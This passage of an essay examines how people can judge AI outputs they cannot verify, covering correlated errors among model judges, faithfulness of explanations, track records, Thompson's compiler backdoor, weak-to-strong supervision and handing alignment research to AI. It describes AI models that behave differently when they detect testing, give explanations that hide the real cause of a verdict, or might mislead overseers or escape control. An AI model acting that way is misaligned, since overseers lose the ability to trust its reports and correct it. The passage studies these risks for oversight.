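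The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single sign error, an example of the 1,000-step problem. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs or clarify their conditions. These 17 manuscripts are only the ones in which people quickly found problems, so the count is weak evidence of how many errors remain.

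Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects what mathematicians have said since. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among those without a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics.

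Lee's colleague was an expert on the problem and had the full text, but he was in much the same position as the freelancers who could not follow an answer about contract law. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many leading mathematicians complained about papers that human readers can barely understand. OpenAI has said it will improve the exposition and citations in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

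Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. This would help readers judge the manuscripts that have no formal proof, because the share of false proofs depends partly on how many problems the model tried and failed to solve, which readers cannot learn from the successes alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model truly solved 400 of the 4,000 problems and produced a convincing but false proof for 2% of the other 3,600. Then 72 of its 472 apparent solutions, or about 15%, would be false. If it had tried only 800 problems and solved the same 400, the same rate of false proofs would give 8 among 408, or about 2%.

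Sometimes readers cannot check any part of an explanation because they do not have the text. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins much of physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until others can read the proof or run a formal version, they have only the company's word that it is correct.

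A proof checker can still help people learn, because it works independently of the AI that wrote the proof. A mathematician who thinks she understands why a theorem is true can rewrite a step, or remove an assumption she thinks is unnecessary, and see whether the checker still accepts the proof. The reviewer could do something similar with a formal model of the shared library. If she tried to prove that two components using the library always read text the same way, she would find that she had to assume their settings matched, but only if whoever wrote the model had thought to include the settings.

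## Can people judge the teacher when they cannot judge the lesson?

Someone who cannot follow a proof can still ask how often its author has been right. Similarly, the reviewer could look for evidence about the AI instead of trying to judge its lesson about shared libraries.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice can do when two experts disagree and she cannot judge the question herself. Facts about a speaker affect how much reason a hearer has to believe him. She has more reason to believe a stranger's sophisticated mathematical claim if he is a mathematics professor than if he is nine years old. If her eyes are closed while someone describes passing cars to her, she should stop believing him if she opens her eyes and sees that he is blindfolded.

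Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could favour one expert over another:

1. the arguments that each gives for one view and against the other;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Goldman's novice only has to choose between two people, so knowing which one is better is enough. The reviewer usually has one AI and must decide whether to rely on it at all. That AI could be the best available and still be too unreliable for the job.

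### Doing well in an argument

A novice who cannot judge an expert's premises may still notice that the expert answers every objection while a rival leaves several unanswered. Goldman calls this *dialectical superiority* and treats it as an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more. He adds that quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also give them.

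Levy (2024) is more pessimistic in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine an expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. This is a serious problem with an AI teacher, since AI has already been more persuasive than champion debaters. A debate between two copies of one model at least removes the difference in skill, so a win is better evidence than a fluent performance by a single AI.

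### When several models agree

The reviewer could also put the exception to several other AI systems. Their agreement might add nothing, as Goldman shows with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose one AI, *X*, endorses a claim, and then a second AI, *Y*, endorses it too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true should be multiplied by

*[P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false)] × [P(Y endorses | X does, true) / P(Y endorses | X does, false)]*

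The first fraction is the evidence from *X*, and the second is what *Y* adds. If *Y* always copies *X*, the second fraction is 1 and *Y* adds nothing. The same is true if *Y* follows *X* only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether *X* is right or wrong.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that this principle does not always hold. For instance, if a follower had chosen her guru because his earlier claims turned out to be true, her choice would give a novice some reason to trust him. But there is no such choice when two models learn the same mistake from the same web pages.

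Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. An outsider who picked those two as independent sources would have been badly misled.

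Voting does not always help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not show which one.

More capable models do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The three were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that accuracy and correlation, when one of two judges is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. When the two agree, they are right about 95% of the time, compared with more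 than 99% if their errors were independent.

A standard formula treats *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent opinions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied it to a panel of nine models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, and the last figure in the table follows from that correlation.

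| Models | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| A panel of nine judges (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

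For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

If the correlation stayed at 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would amount to only 2.6 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* goes beyond its evidence in concluding that no panel of current models can do better. Hossain and colleagues got the equivalent of 3.8 by mixing six leading models with five small ones, because the two groups shared few errors. But the formula measures how much separate information a panel provides, not how often its majority is right, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

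The choice of models therefore matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 47% of the time in one pair and 2% in another. But people need questions with known answers to find a pair like the second, and that pair might behave differently on questions without known answers.

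Even if five models agreed with the reviewer's exception, they might all have learned it from documentation that leaves out the settings. One model that disagreed and named the setting would help her more, because she could check its claim by running the library.

### Appraisals and interests

The reviewer could rely on someone else's appraisal of the AI. Goldman counts credentials as a form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. Levy replies that the novice then has the same problem in deciding which appraisers to trust.

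The appraiser also has to know the right answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested what happens when a model grades other models using its own answers as the answer key. It overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and it underrated more accurate models because it marked correct answers wrong when they differed from its own. An appraiser who knows less than the AI can make the same errors.

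Appraisers may have interests of their own. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have funded more promising drugs, so the difference does not prove that anyone lied, but it is still a reason to prefer an appraiser whom the AI's developer does not pay.

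The AI's own closest equivalent to a personal interest is a tendency that its training rewarded. The reviewer may know that the developer trained it on human approval, which can make wrong answers more convincing. That justifies some caution, but it doesn't show her which answers are wrong. It may not help her choose another AI either, because many developers use similar training. Goldman notes that novices have more difficulty detecting a bias when a whole field shares it.

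### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An AI might pass code because a comment in it says that a senior engineer has approved it, but cite shared libraries as the reason. A reviewer who knew the real cause would distrust the AI's verdict on any code with such a comment, but she can learn the cause from the explanation only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually led to the verdict.

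Researchers can test faithfulness by asking an AI a question, then asking it again with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the AI switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions it. In an invented example, the hint changes 40 of 100 answers, and the explanation mentions it in 12 of those 40 cases. In the other 28, or 70%, the explanation leaves out a known cause of the answer. A better score would be reassuring only about the kinds of influence that the researchers thought to plant.

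People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. For example, participants in Palod and colleagues' study most often found defences written by a different model helpful. A reviewer with a faithful explanation would know exactly which rule to test, but the rule could still be false.

### What a clean record shows

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can sometimes check an expert's past answers without sharing his knowledge, because a question that only experts can answer today may be easy for anyone later. Only a specialist can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day people there will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, someone who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works again. An expert who is repeatedly right when thousands of answers were possible is very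 unlikely to be guessing.

If specialists check 300 of the AI's answers and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% error rate the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%. More generally, if they find no errors in *n* answers, they can say with the same confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 correct answers in a row. A rate just under 1% might be acceptable in a tutor, but at that rate a system that makes 10,000 changes to a program each month could introduce almost 100 faulty ones.

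This calculation applies only to questions from the pool that the specialists sampled at random. Suppose the AI judges 1,000 pieces of code. It makes no errors on the 900 that the reviewer could check herself, and 20 errors on the 100 that fall under its exception. If specialists check 300 pieces drawn at random from all 1,000, they should expect about six errors, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a thousand. If the reviewer draws her 300 from the 900 she can check, she will find no errors, however badly the AI does on the rest.

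Questions that people can check are likely to differ from those they can't. They tend to be easier and closer to what people already know. Developers can also reward correct answers to them, but may end up rewarding convincing answers to the others. A human simulator could answer every checkable question correctly and still be wrong whenever people are.

Some of the hard questions become checkable with time. The reviewer could record the AI's verdicts now and compare them with the flaws found over the next few years, but this comparison would leave out flaws that nobody finds. Levy points out a similar gap in what a driver knows about her mechanic. If her new brake pads work well, she has evidence that he can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

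A better method is to pay specialists to check a random sample of the AI's hard cases, even if each check takes a week. If they found no errors in 300 cases, that would support the 1% bound for the cases that matter most. This works for claims the reviewer can't verify only for lack of time or expertise, but not for claims that nobody can check yet.

A track record is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise when someone is testing it, because the model may behave differently outside tests. Overseers can reduce this problem by sampling answers that the model has already given in its ordinary work.

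The record also covers only one version of the system. Goldman argues that people can extend some trust from proven experts to their students, because the experts probably pass on the methods that made them successful. The next version of an AI may have been trained differently and have different faults, so the old record is weaker evidence about it.

### Does truthfulness carry over to harder questions?

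Track records on easy questions would be more useful if truthfulness on them reliably carried over to hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that depend on this. *Easy-to-hard* methods learn from easy examples with correct labels. *Unsupervised elicitation* uses no labels and looks for patterns among a model's answers, such as logical consistency. The researchers knew the correct answers to the hard tasks but withheld them from the methods.

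Some of the methods use the model's internals instead of what it writes. The researchers gave the model each claim twice, followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the numbers that one layer produced. A *truth probe* is a direction in the space of these numbers, similar to those Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero. The probe's score for a claim depends on how far apart the two versions are along that direction. In the easy-to-hard version, the researchers found the direction using simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder material.

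The first challenge was to ignore a distraction. Each school mathematics problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The remark reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing a solution's punctuation had a smaller effect, and changing its tense had very little. Almost every method sorted a set of political statements more by political leaning than by truth, even though the prompt asked which were factually correct.

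The second challenge was to find rare failures. The methods had to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, given training sequences that were all, or 99%, safe. The easy-to-hard probe did not use those training sequences. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the figure was 67%. No other method exceeded 75% in either model. The 87% is remarkable for a probe built from comparisons of numbers, but it comes from one task, and the probe did well only in the larger model.

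The last challenge mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would have been confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but every method was about equally confident about both. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that one method classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

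No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only sometimes. The researchers did not test methods that retrain the model itself, or models that might deliberately interfere. They also used models much weaker than today's best, so the results don't rule out that truthfulness can carry over.

An earlier study, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), suggests why methods without labels fail. It defined good poems as those that mention the sun, without telling the model. Its method did no better than guessing, because nothing led the model to connect the sun with quality. Such methods can find only distinctions already prominent in the model. If what people believe is more prominent than what is true, the methods may find what people believe instead.

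Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the answers to the hard questions. An overseer who used the same methods because she lacked the answers might not notice such failures.

Inspecting the AI's internals could still help detect deception. If the AI told the reviewer that its exception was safe while its internals represented it as unsafe, a good probe might detect the mismatch. But if the AI was honestly mistaken about the library, even a perfect probe would show only that the AI believed its claim. Someone also has to test the probe on claims with known answers, so its track record has the same limits as the AI's.

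### Learning where an AI is reliable

Knowing where an AI makes errors is more useful than knowing its overall error rate. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tried to teach people recruited online where an AI's errors fall. They first examined a real system but found only a few small areas where it went wrong. They then simulated an AI that answered questions about short passages and was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

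Each person in the teaching group answered nine questions, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer to each, and looked at related examples that showed how widely the lesson applied. They then wrote a rule in their own words, for example that the AI was good at soccer but not at other sports. In the test, they could answer each of 15 new questions themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer.

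The 50 people in this group scored 58.2 out of 100, and 50 untaught people scored 57.6. The untaught group had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. In the taught group, the 25 who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 and the others scored 53.5. Knowing the AI's weak topics may have caused this difference, but people who read more carefully would probably have written better rules and given better answers anyway.

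Mozannar later worked on a system that finds situations where people trust an AI too much or too little, describes them in words and turns them into practice exercises. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reports that practice improved people's accuracy by about 5% when they looked for traffic lights in blurred images. The practice helped less on multiple-choice questions, possibly because the AI's explanations already gave people clues about when to trust it. People who received recommendations about when to trust the AI, but no practice, did worse and took longer.

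This kind of training could help the reviewer a lot if specialists had already checked some of the code that falls under the exception. By practising on that code, she might learn that the AI's verdicts are unreliable when the library has unusual settings, and so learn what was wrong with the original lesson. Without the specialists' verdicts, the training could show her the AI's weak points only on code she can already judge.

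### Where the trust comes from

Levy objects that each of Goldman's criteria takes expertise to apply, though he does not deny that people use them or that they often guide people well. For example, a novice who wants to weigh a consensus has to know how much the experts rely on one another and how much reliance is normal in their field. He thinks the criteria help people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but cannot help someone who has no idea whom to trust.

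This fits the evidence about AI. Researchers can measure shared errors because they have answer keys. Similarly, 300 clean answers are useful evidence only if the people who checked them were competent. But the reviewer is better placed than the novices Levy worries about, who face public disputes where dishonest parties try to obscure the record. She already has good reason to trust some security specialists, who trained without the AI, and her company can choose which answers they check.

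If they check a random sample of the hard cases, she can estimate how often the AI will be wrong on such cases and decide whether that rate is acceptable. She still won't know which verdicts are wrong, and in her work the error rate understates the danger because attackers do not choose their targets at random. If all the AI's errors come from one false exception, an attacker who discovers it can look for code that the exception lets through, and a low error rate will give the company little protection.

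## Is some unverified trust unavoidable?

The specialists who check the AI's hard cases have never checked most of what they rely on. They use testing tools that other people wrote, and know about most past attacks only from reports. If the best human checkers depend on unverified trust, it may be unreasonable to expect an overseer of AI to do without it.

### A paper that no author could check alone

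Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that even scientists rely on claims they cannot check. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors about short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then looked through millions of pictures, measured 300,000 events and found 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

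According to Hardwig, someone can have good reason to believe a claim because she has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. She may not understand the expert's reasons even after someone explains them. She can ask other experts how good this one is, but then she relies on them too. She could study the subject and stop depending on that expert, but if she tried to do this for everything she believed, her beliefs would become cruder and less reliable.

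Hardwig adds that a chain of such appeals has to end with someone who has the evidence. The code reviewer might rely on a specialist, who relies on the shared library's developers, who have read its code. But if the AI discovered the rule about shared libraries and nobody else has examined the rule, the chain ends with the AI. The reviewer would then need good reason to believe that the AI had investigated properly, which is what she was trying to find out.

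In 1991, Hardwig went further and concluded that scientists cannot do without trust in one another, or even in one another's character (quoted in Kappel 2014, *Believing on Trust*). He considered whether self-interest or official safeguards could keep researchers honest, but decided that neither was strong enough because cheats are caught too rarely. Jonathan Adler and Alvin Goldman thought he underestimated how much evidence scientists have about one another. Such evidence makes the trust less blind, but nobody can collect all of it personally.

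### Trusting a machine

Mathematics seemed to be an exception until 1976, because a sufficiently patient reader could check a proof line by line. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two adjacent regions match. According to *Proofs Versus Experiments*, the proof had more than a thousand subcases that nobody could practically construct without running programs. Appel and Haken themselves wrote that nobody can check its correctness without a computer. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) recounts how the proof forced mathematicians to question what a proof is.

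In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem has changed the meaning of "proof". On the traditional view, a person can survey a proof from beginning to end and see that its conclusion must be true. Readers of this proof instead rely on evidence that the computer worked properly, much as they would with an experiment. Tymoczko compared them to imaginary Martian mathematicians who accept theorems because a genius called Simon says they are true.

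People who rely on a computer are better off than these Martians. Engineers understand how the machine works, and other people can repeat the calculation with different programs on different machines. Mathematicians have since put the proof into a form that a proof checker can verify. People still have to trust the checker, but it is a fairly small program that many people have examined and that has worked on many other proofs.

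Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a harder case in a 1984 lecture. A compiler is a program that translates source code written by people into machine instructions. An attacker could alter a compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this alteration, so the attacker adds a second one: whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both alterations into the result. The attacker can then delete both from the source code. Every new compiler built with the altered one will still contain them, but reading the source code will no longer reveal them.

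Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than a statement that it is safe. He could have hidden the attack even lower, in the hardware's microcode, and according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), such attacks are harder to detect at lower levels. wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016) mentions two real attacks of this kind, one on the programming tool Delphi in 2009 and one on Apple's Xcode in 2015.

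Programmers do have a defence, called *diverse double-compiling*. Suppose a company suspects compiler A, which supposedly built itself from source code that the company has read. The company first compiles that source code with an unrelated compiler, B, to get a new version of A. The new version's machine instructions will differ from the original's because B translates differently, but it should do whatever the source code specifies. The company then uses the new version to compile the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with A, the result should match A bit for bit.

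If they match, A contains nothing hidden unless B contains the same hidden addition. The company can check A this way without knowing whether B is trustworthy. It only needs to assume that nobody has corrupted both compilers in the same way, which is much easier to believe than that nobody has corrupted A.

The reviewer can't do this with her AI. A compiler's source code specifies exactly what the compiler should produce, but nobody has written down what an AI ought to conclude about shared libraries. Two honest models might explain the rule in different words, so a mismatch would be little evidence that either was wrong. They might also have learned the same mistake, which makes a match weaker evidence than it is for compilers.

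### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

Nearly all philosophers agree that people can gain knowledge from what others tell them. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, notes that even the eighteenth-century sceptic David Hume called reasoning from testimony necessary to human life. Philosophers disagree, however, about what a hearer needs before she may believe a speaker.

Hume's followers require a hearer to have positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Some want evidence that testimony is reliable in general. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that nobody could collect this evidence. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the problem. A hearer might use Bill's word to confirm what Alice said, then Carly's word to confirm that Bill is reliable, but eventually she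 would need yet another witness or have to return to Alice, whose word she was trying to confirm. Other followers of Hume require only evidence about this speaker on this occasion. That evidence is easier to get, but requiring it seems to rule out a three-year-old learning from her parents, or a traveller believing a stranger's directions to her hotel.

Followers of Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, including Coady, hold that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. Their critics give the example of a person who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no particular reason to doubt the report, but the critics argue that believing it would still be irrational.

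An AI is more like the aliens than like the stranger in the street. Reid defended default trust because he thought people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe others, and have some sense of when not to believe them. The reviewer cannot assume that training has made her AI tend to tell the truth, since training on human approval can reward answers that merely sound right. Her sense of when someone is misleading her presumably comes from dealing with people, so it may not work on an AI. Reid's followers could also count her knowledge of how such training can go wrong as a reason for doubt. So on either theory, she needs positive evidence about the AI before she relies on it for anything important.

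Hume's requirement is hard to meet even if she gets that evidence from the specialists, because their reports are also testimony. But she may have her own reasons to trust them after watching their attacks succeed for years, and she has no such history with a new AI.

Some trust may be even more basic. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's late notes on certainty to argue that people acquire the "hinges" of inquiry partly through trust. These hinges are the assumptions that all their ways of gaining knowledge depend on. For example, a child who doubted everything her teachers said would never learn what counts as a reason for doubt.

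### From "some trust" to "this trust"

These arguments make a good case that every overseer has to trust something she hasn't verified, but they don't show that she has to trust any particular thing, let alone that she would be right to.

On Kappel's account, trust is justified and can give a person knowledge if the source is trustworthy, her trust is *discriminating*, meaning that it tends to pick out trustworthy sources, and she remains sensitive to evidence against the source. Someone who would have believed any source does not gain knowledge when she happens to believe a trustworthy one.

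The reviewer can't just decide that the AI is trustworthy, but she and her company can help meet the other conditions. On Kappel's account, a social system can do the discriminating for her. For instance, if her company refused to use any AI that had failed the specialists' tests, her trust could be discriminating even if she had never seen the results.

The AI taught her to see the flawed code as safe, which may make her less sensitive to evidence that it isn't. She can satisfy Kappel's condition only if other people who did not learn the exception from the AI can notice the problem and overrule her.

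### What trust in human experts depends on

Trust in human experts often works because they are numerous and partly independent, they can lose their reputation or job, and their critics are about as capable as they are. Organisations can create some of these conditions for AI.

Diversity Reading List's *Epistemic dependence* summarises an argument that a mathematician who uses a proof without checking it herself protects her own work and other people's by waiting until several experts have checked it. These checks help less if the experts tend to miss the same errors. Suppose two experts each miss 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4% of errors. If the second misses 60% of the errors that the first missed, as can happen with AI models, both will miss 12%. A company can easily run a thousand copies of a model, but getting independent checks is much harder. Combining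 models from different developers can reduce the overlap.

The risk to her career may deter a scientist from inventing data, though Hardwig doubted that this was enough. Nobody should count on the threat of punishment to deter an AI model, and penalizing a model for the errors people detect may teach it to make errors they miss. But a company can stop using a model, and a contract can make the developer pay for the damage. These risks give the developer a reason to look for faults, as long as someone outside the developer's organization can eventually discover them.

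Critics of similar ability are the condition most clearly missing. Hardwig says bias matters less between equals than between an expert and a layperson, because equals can evaluate each other's arguments and will detect the bias. When an AI knows more than any human expert, its only equals are other AI systems. Debate tries to use their criticism of one another, but people then have to trust that the critics are not all making the same mistake.

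AI behaviour is easier to test than human behaviour. In an essay on controlling the motivations of advanced AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by ethics and law. By contrast, researchers can test an AI in a huge variety of situations at computer speed, change one detail at a time to find out what causes a worrying response, and repeat the tests throughout training. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may soon undergo far more behavioural testing than people do, even people in positions where trust matters most.

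But Carlsmith also describes a problem that more testing cannot remove, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Researchers can test an AI only in situations where bad behaviour would do limited harm. They cannot safely give it a real chance to escape their control to find out what it would do. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him, although the friend has never had the chance to show it. He thinks the same inference is harder to make about an AI, partly because people may misjudge its behaviour even in the safe tests, and partly because it may be trying to mislead them.

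### Can the overseer do without learning?

Some researchers have looked for ways to supervise a stronger AI without first teaching its overseer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and others at OpenAI tested whether a strong model could learn from a weak supervisor without picking up the supervisor's mistakes. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels.

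Their measure was the share of the gap between the weak and the strong model that the weak labels recovered:

*share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)*

The *student* is the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and the *ceiling* is the score of the strong model trained on correct labels. In a hypothetical case where the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

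When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a supervisor comparable to the much weaker GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct answers, across a range of language tasks. Changing the training to encourage confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. So a strong model can outperform its supervisor. But results were particularly poor for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task close to the overseer's own, and no method worked consistently in every setting.

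The student does better than its supervisor if it can already represent the task well and only needs the labels to indicate which task to do. The hope is that it will then treat the supervisor's mistakes as noise. The reviewer's mistakes would be harder to ignore, because she mislabels dangerous code whenever it falls under the exception. A strong model could easily learn this pattern, and it would then fit her labels better than a model that labeled all the code correctly.

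Burns and colleagues mention two weaknesses in their own comparison. First, future models will probably know a great deal about how people behave, so, like the human simulator, they may copy a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. Second, GPT-4 had learned from text in which people did many of these tasks well, and nobody has written such text about tasks beyond human ability.

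An organisation that used this method would have to trust that training had carried over from cases the supervisor could judge to cases she couldn't, but it would not have to trust an explanation. Burns and colleagues could measure how well training carried over because they had correct labels, which the supervisor lacks for the cases she can't judge.

Another approach is to assume that the overseer will make mistakes and try to correct for them. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be grasping the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that if developers knew what people had believed, the developers could treat the approval as being for grasping the ball instead of for blocking the view.

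In their mathematics, each piece of behaviour has a number of features, and a person values each feature to some degree. Her score for the behaviour is

*score = Σ (how strongly she believes a feature is present × how much she values it)*

The true value is based on what is actually there instead of what she believes is there. If developers know her beliefs and her scores, they can try to work out her values and then apply them to the facts.

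Suppose the reviewer scores three changes to the program. The AI uses her scores to estimate how much she values usefulness and how much she dislikes danger.

| Change | What it really is | What she believes it is | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Useful and safe | Useful and safe | 5 |
| B | Useful and dangerous | Useful and dangerous | −15 |
| C | Useful and dangerous | Useful and safe | 5 |

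If the AI ignores her beliefs, it averages the scores of the two useful but dangerous changes, −15 for B and 5 for C, and gets −5. Change A scored 5, so danger seems to lower a score by 10 points. If the AI accounts for the exception having misled her about change C, it estimates the effect of danger from change B alone and gets the right answer, 20 points. It can then work out that change C deserves −15 and that she would have rejected it if she hadn't been misled.

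The AI would then correct her mistake without her ever learning about it, but only if it had an accurate model of her beliefs. If the AI assumed that she had noticed the danger in change C, it would again conclude that danger lowers a change's score by only 10 points. If every dangerous change had looked safe to her, her scores would contain no information about how much she dislikes danger, so the AI could not infer it even with a perfect model of her beliefs. Lang and Forré work out when such ambiguities disappear.

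They accept that nobody could write down a person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features she thinks in terms of. They look for a looser model that can represent everything an exact model of her beliefs could, and tentatively propose building it from a large general-purpose AI. The reviewer no longer has to trust the AI's lesson, but she has to trust an AI's account of what the code does and what she wrongly believed about it. She could hardly check the account of her wrong beliefs, since if she knew which ones were false, she would already have changed them.

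### Should people hand alignment research to AI?

The problem of trust is most serious in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published plans in which AI systems help align more capable ones. If people misjudge the AI systems' work, they may build a flawed system and then rely on it to help align the next one.

The case for handing the work over does not require anyone to verify every result. Some advocates would do it once an AI had shown no sign of seriously faking its good behaviour, had looked competent and safe to the people who studied it, and seemed likely to stay that way without them. They would train it to revise its views as the most reasonable people do when they see new evidence, rather than to repeat people's present opinions about alignment, which may be wrong. If this worked, an AI that had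 done the equivalent of many years of research should reach conclusions about as good as those people would have reached in that time.

People may not have those years, because AI could also speed up the development of more dangerous systems. On this argument, a well-tested AI should be compared with what a hurried group of people would manage alone, and it could be the better choice even if nobody could follow all of its work. Carlsmith hopes that AI labour will greatly speed up the science of controlling AI motivations. He would first make sure that a system follows instructions in safe tests, second that it isn't faking this obedience, third that it would also obey where disobedience would be disastrous, and fourth that the instructions rule out harmful behaviour. He thinks the first three steps raise deep problems, and he is not sure that his outline deserves to be called a plan.

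Critics reply that training can't give an AI good judgement if its trainers can't recognise good judgement. Their example is a funder that holds an essay contest to find out what it has got wrong about the risks of AI. If the judges always choose an essay arguing that the risks are even smaller than the funder thinks, an AI trained on their verdicts would learn to write reassuring essays. Training it to revise its views reasonably has the same problem, because someone has to judge which revisions are reasonable. Training it on tasks with checkable answers would avoid biased judges, but its developers would then have to assume that good performance on those tasks carries over to alignment research, where people often cannot check the answer.

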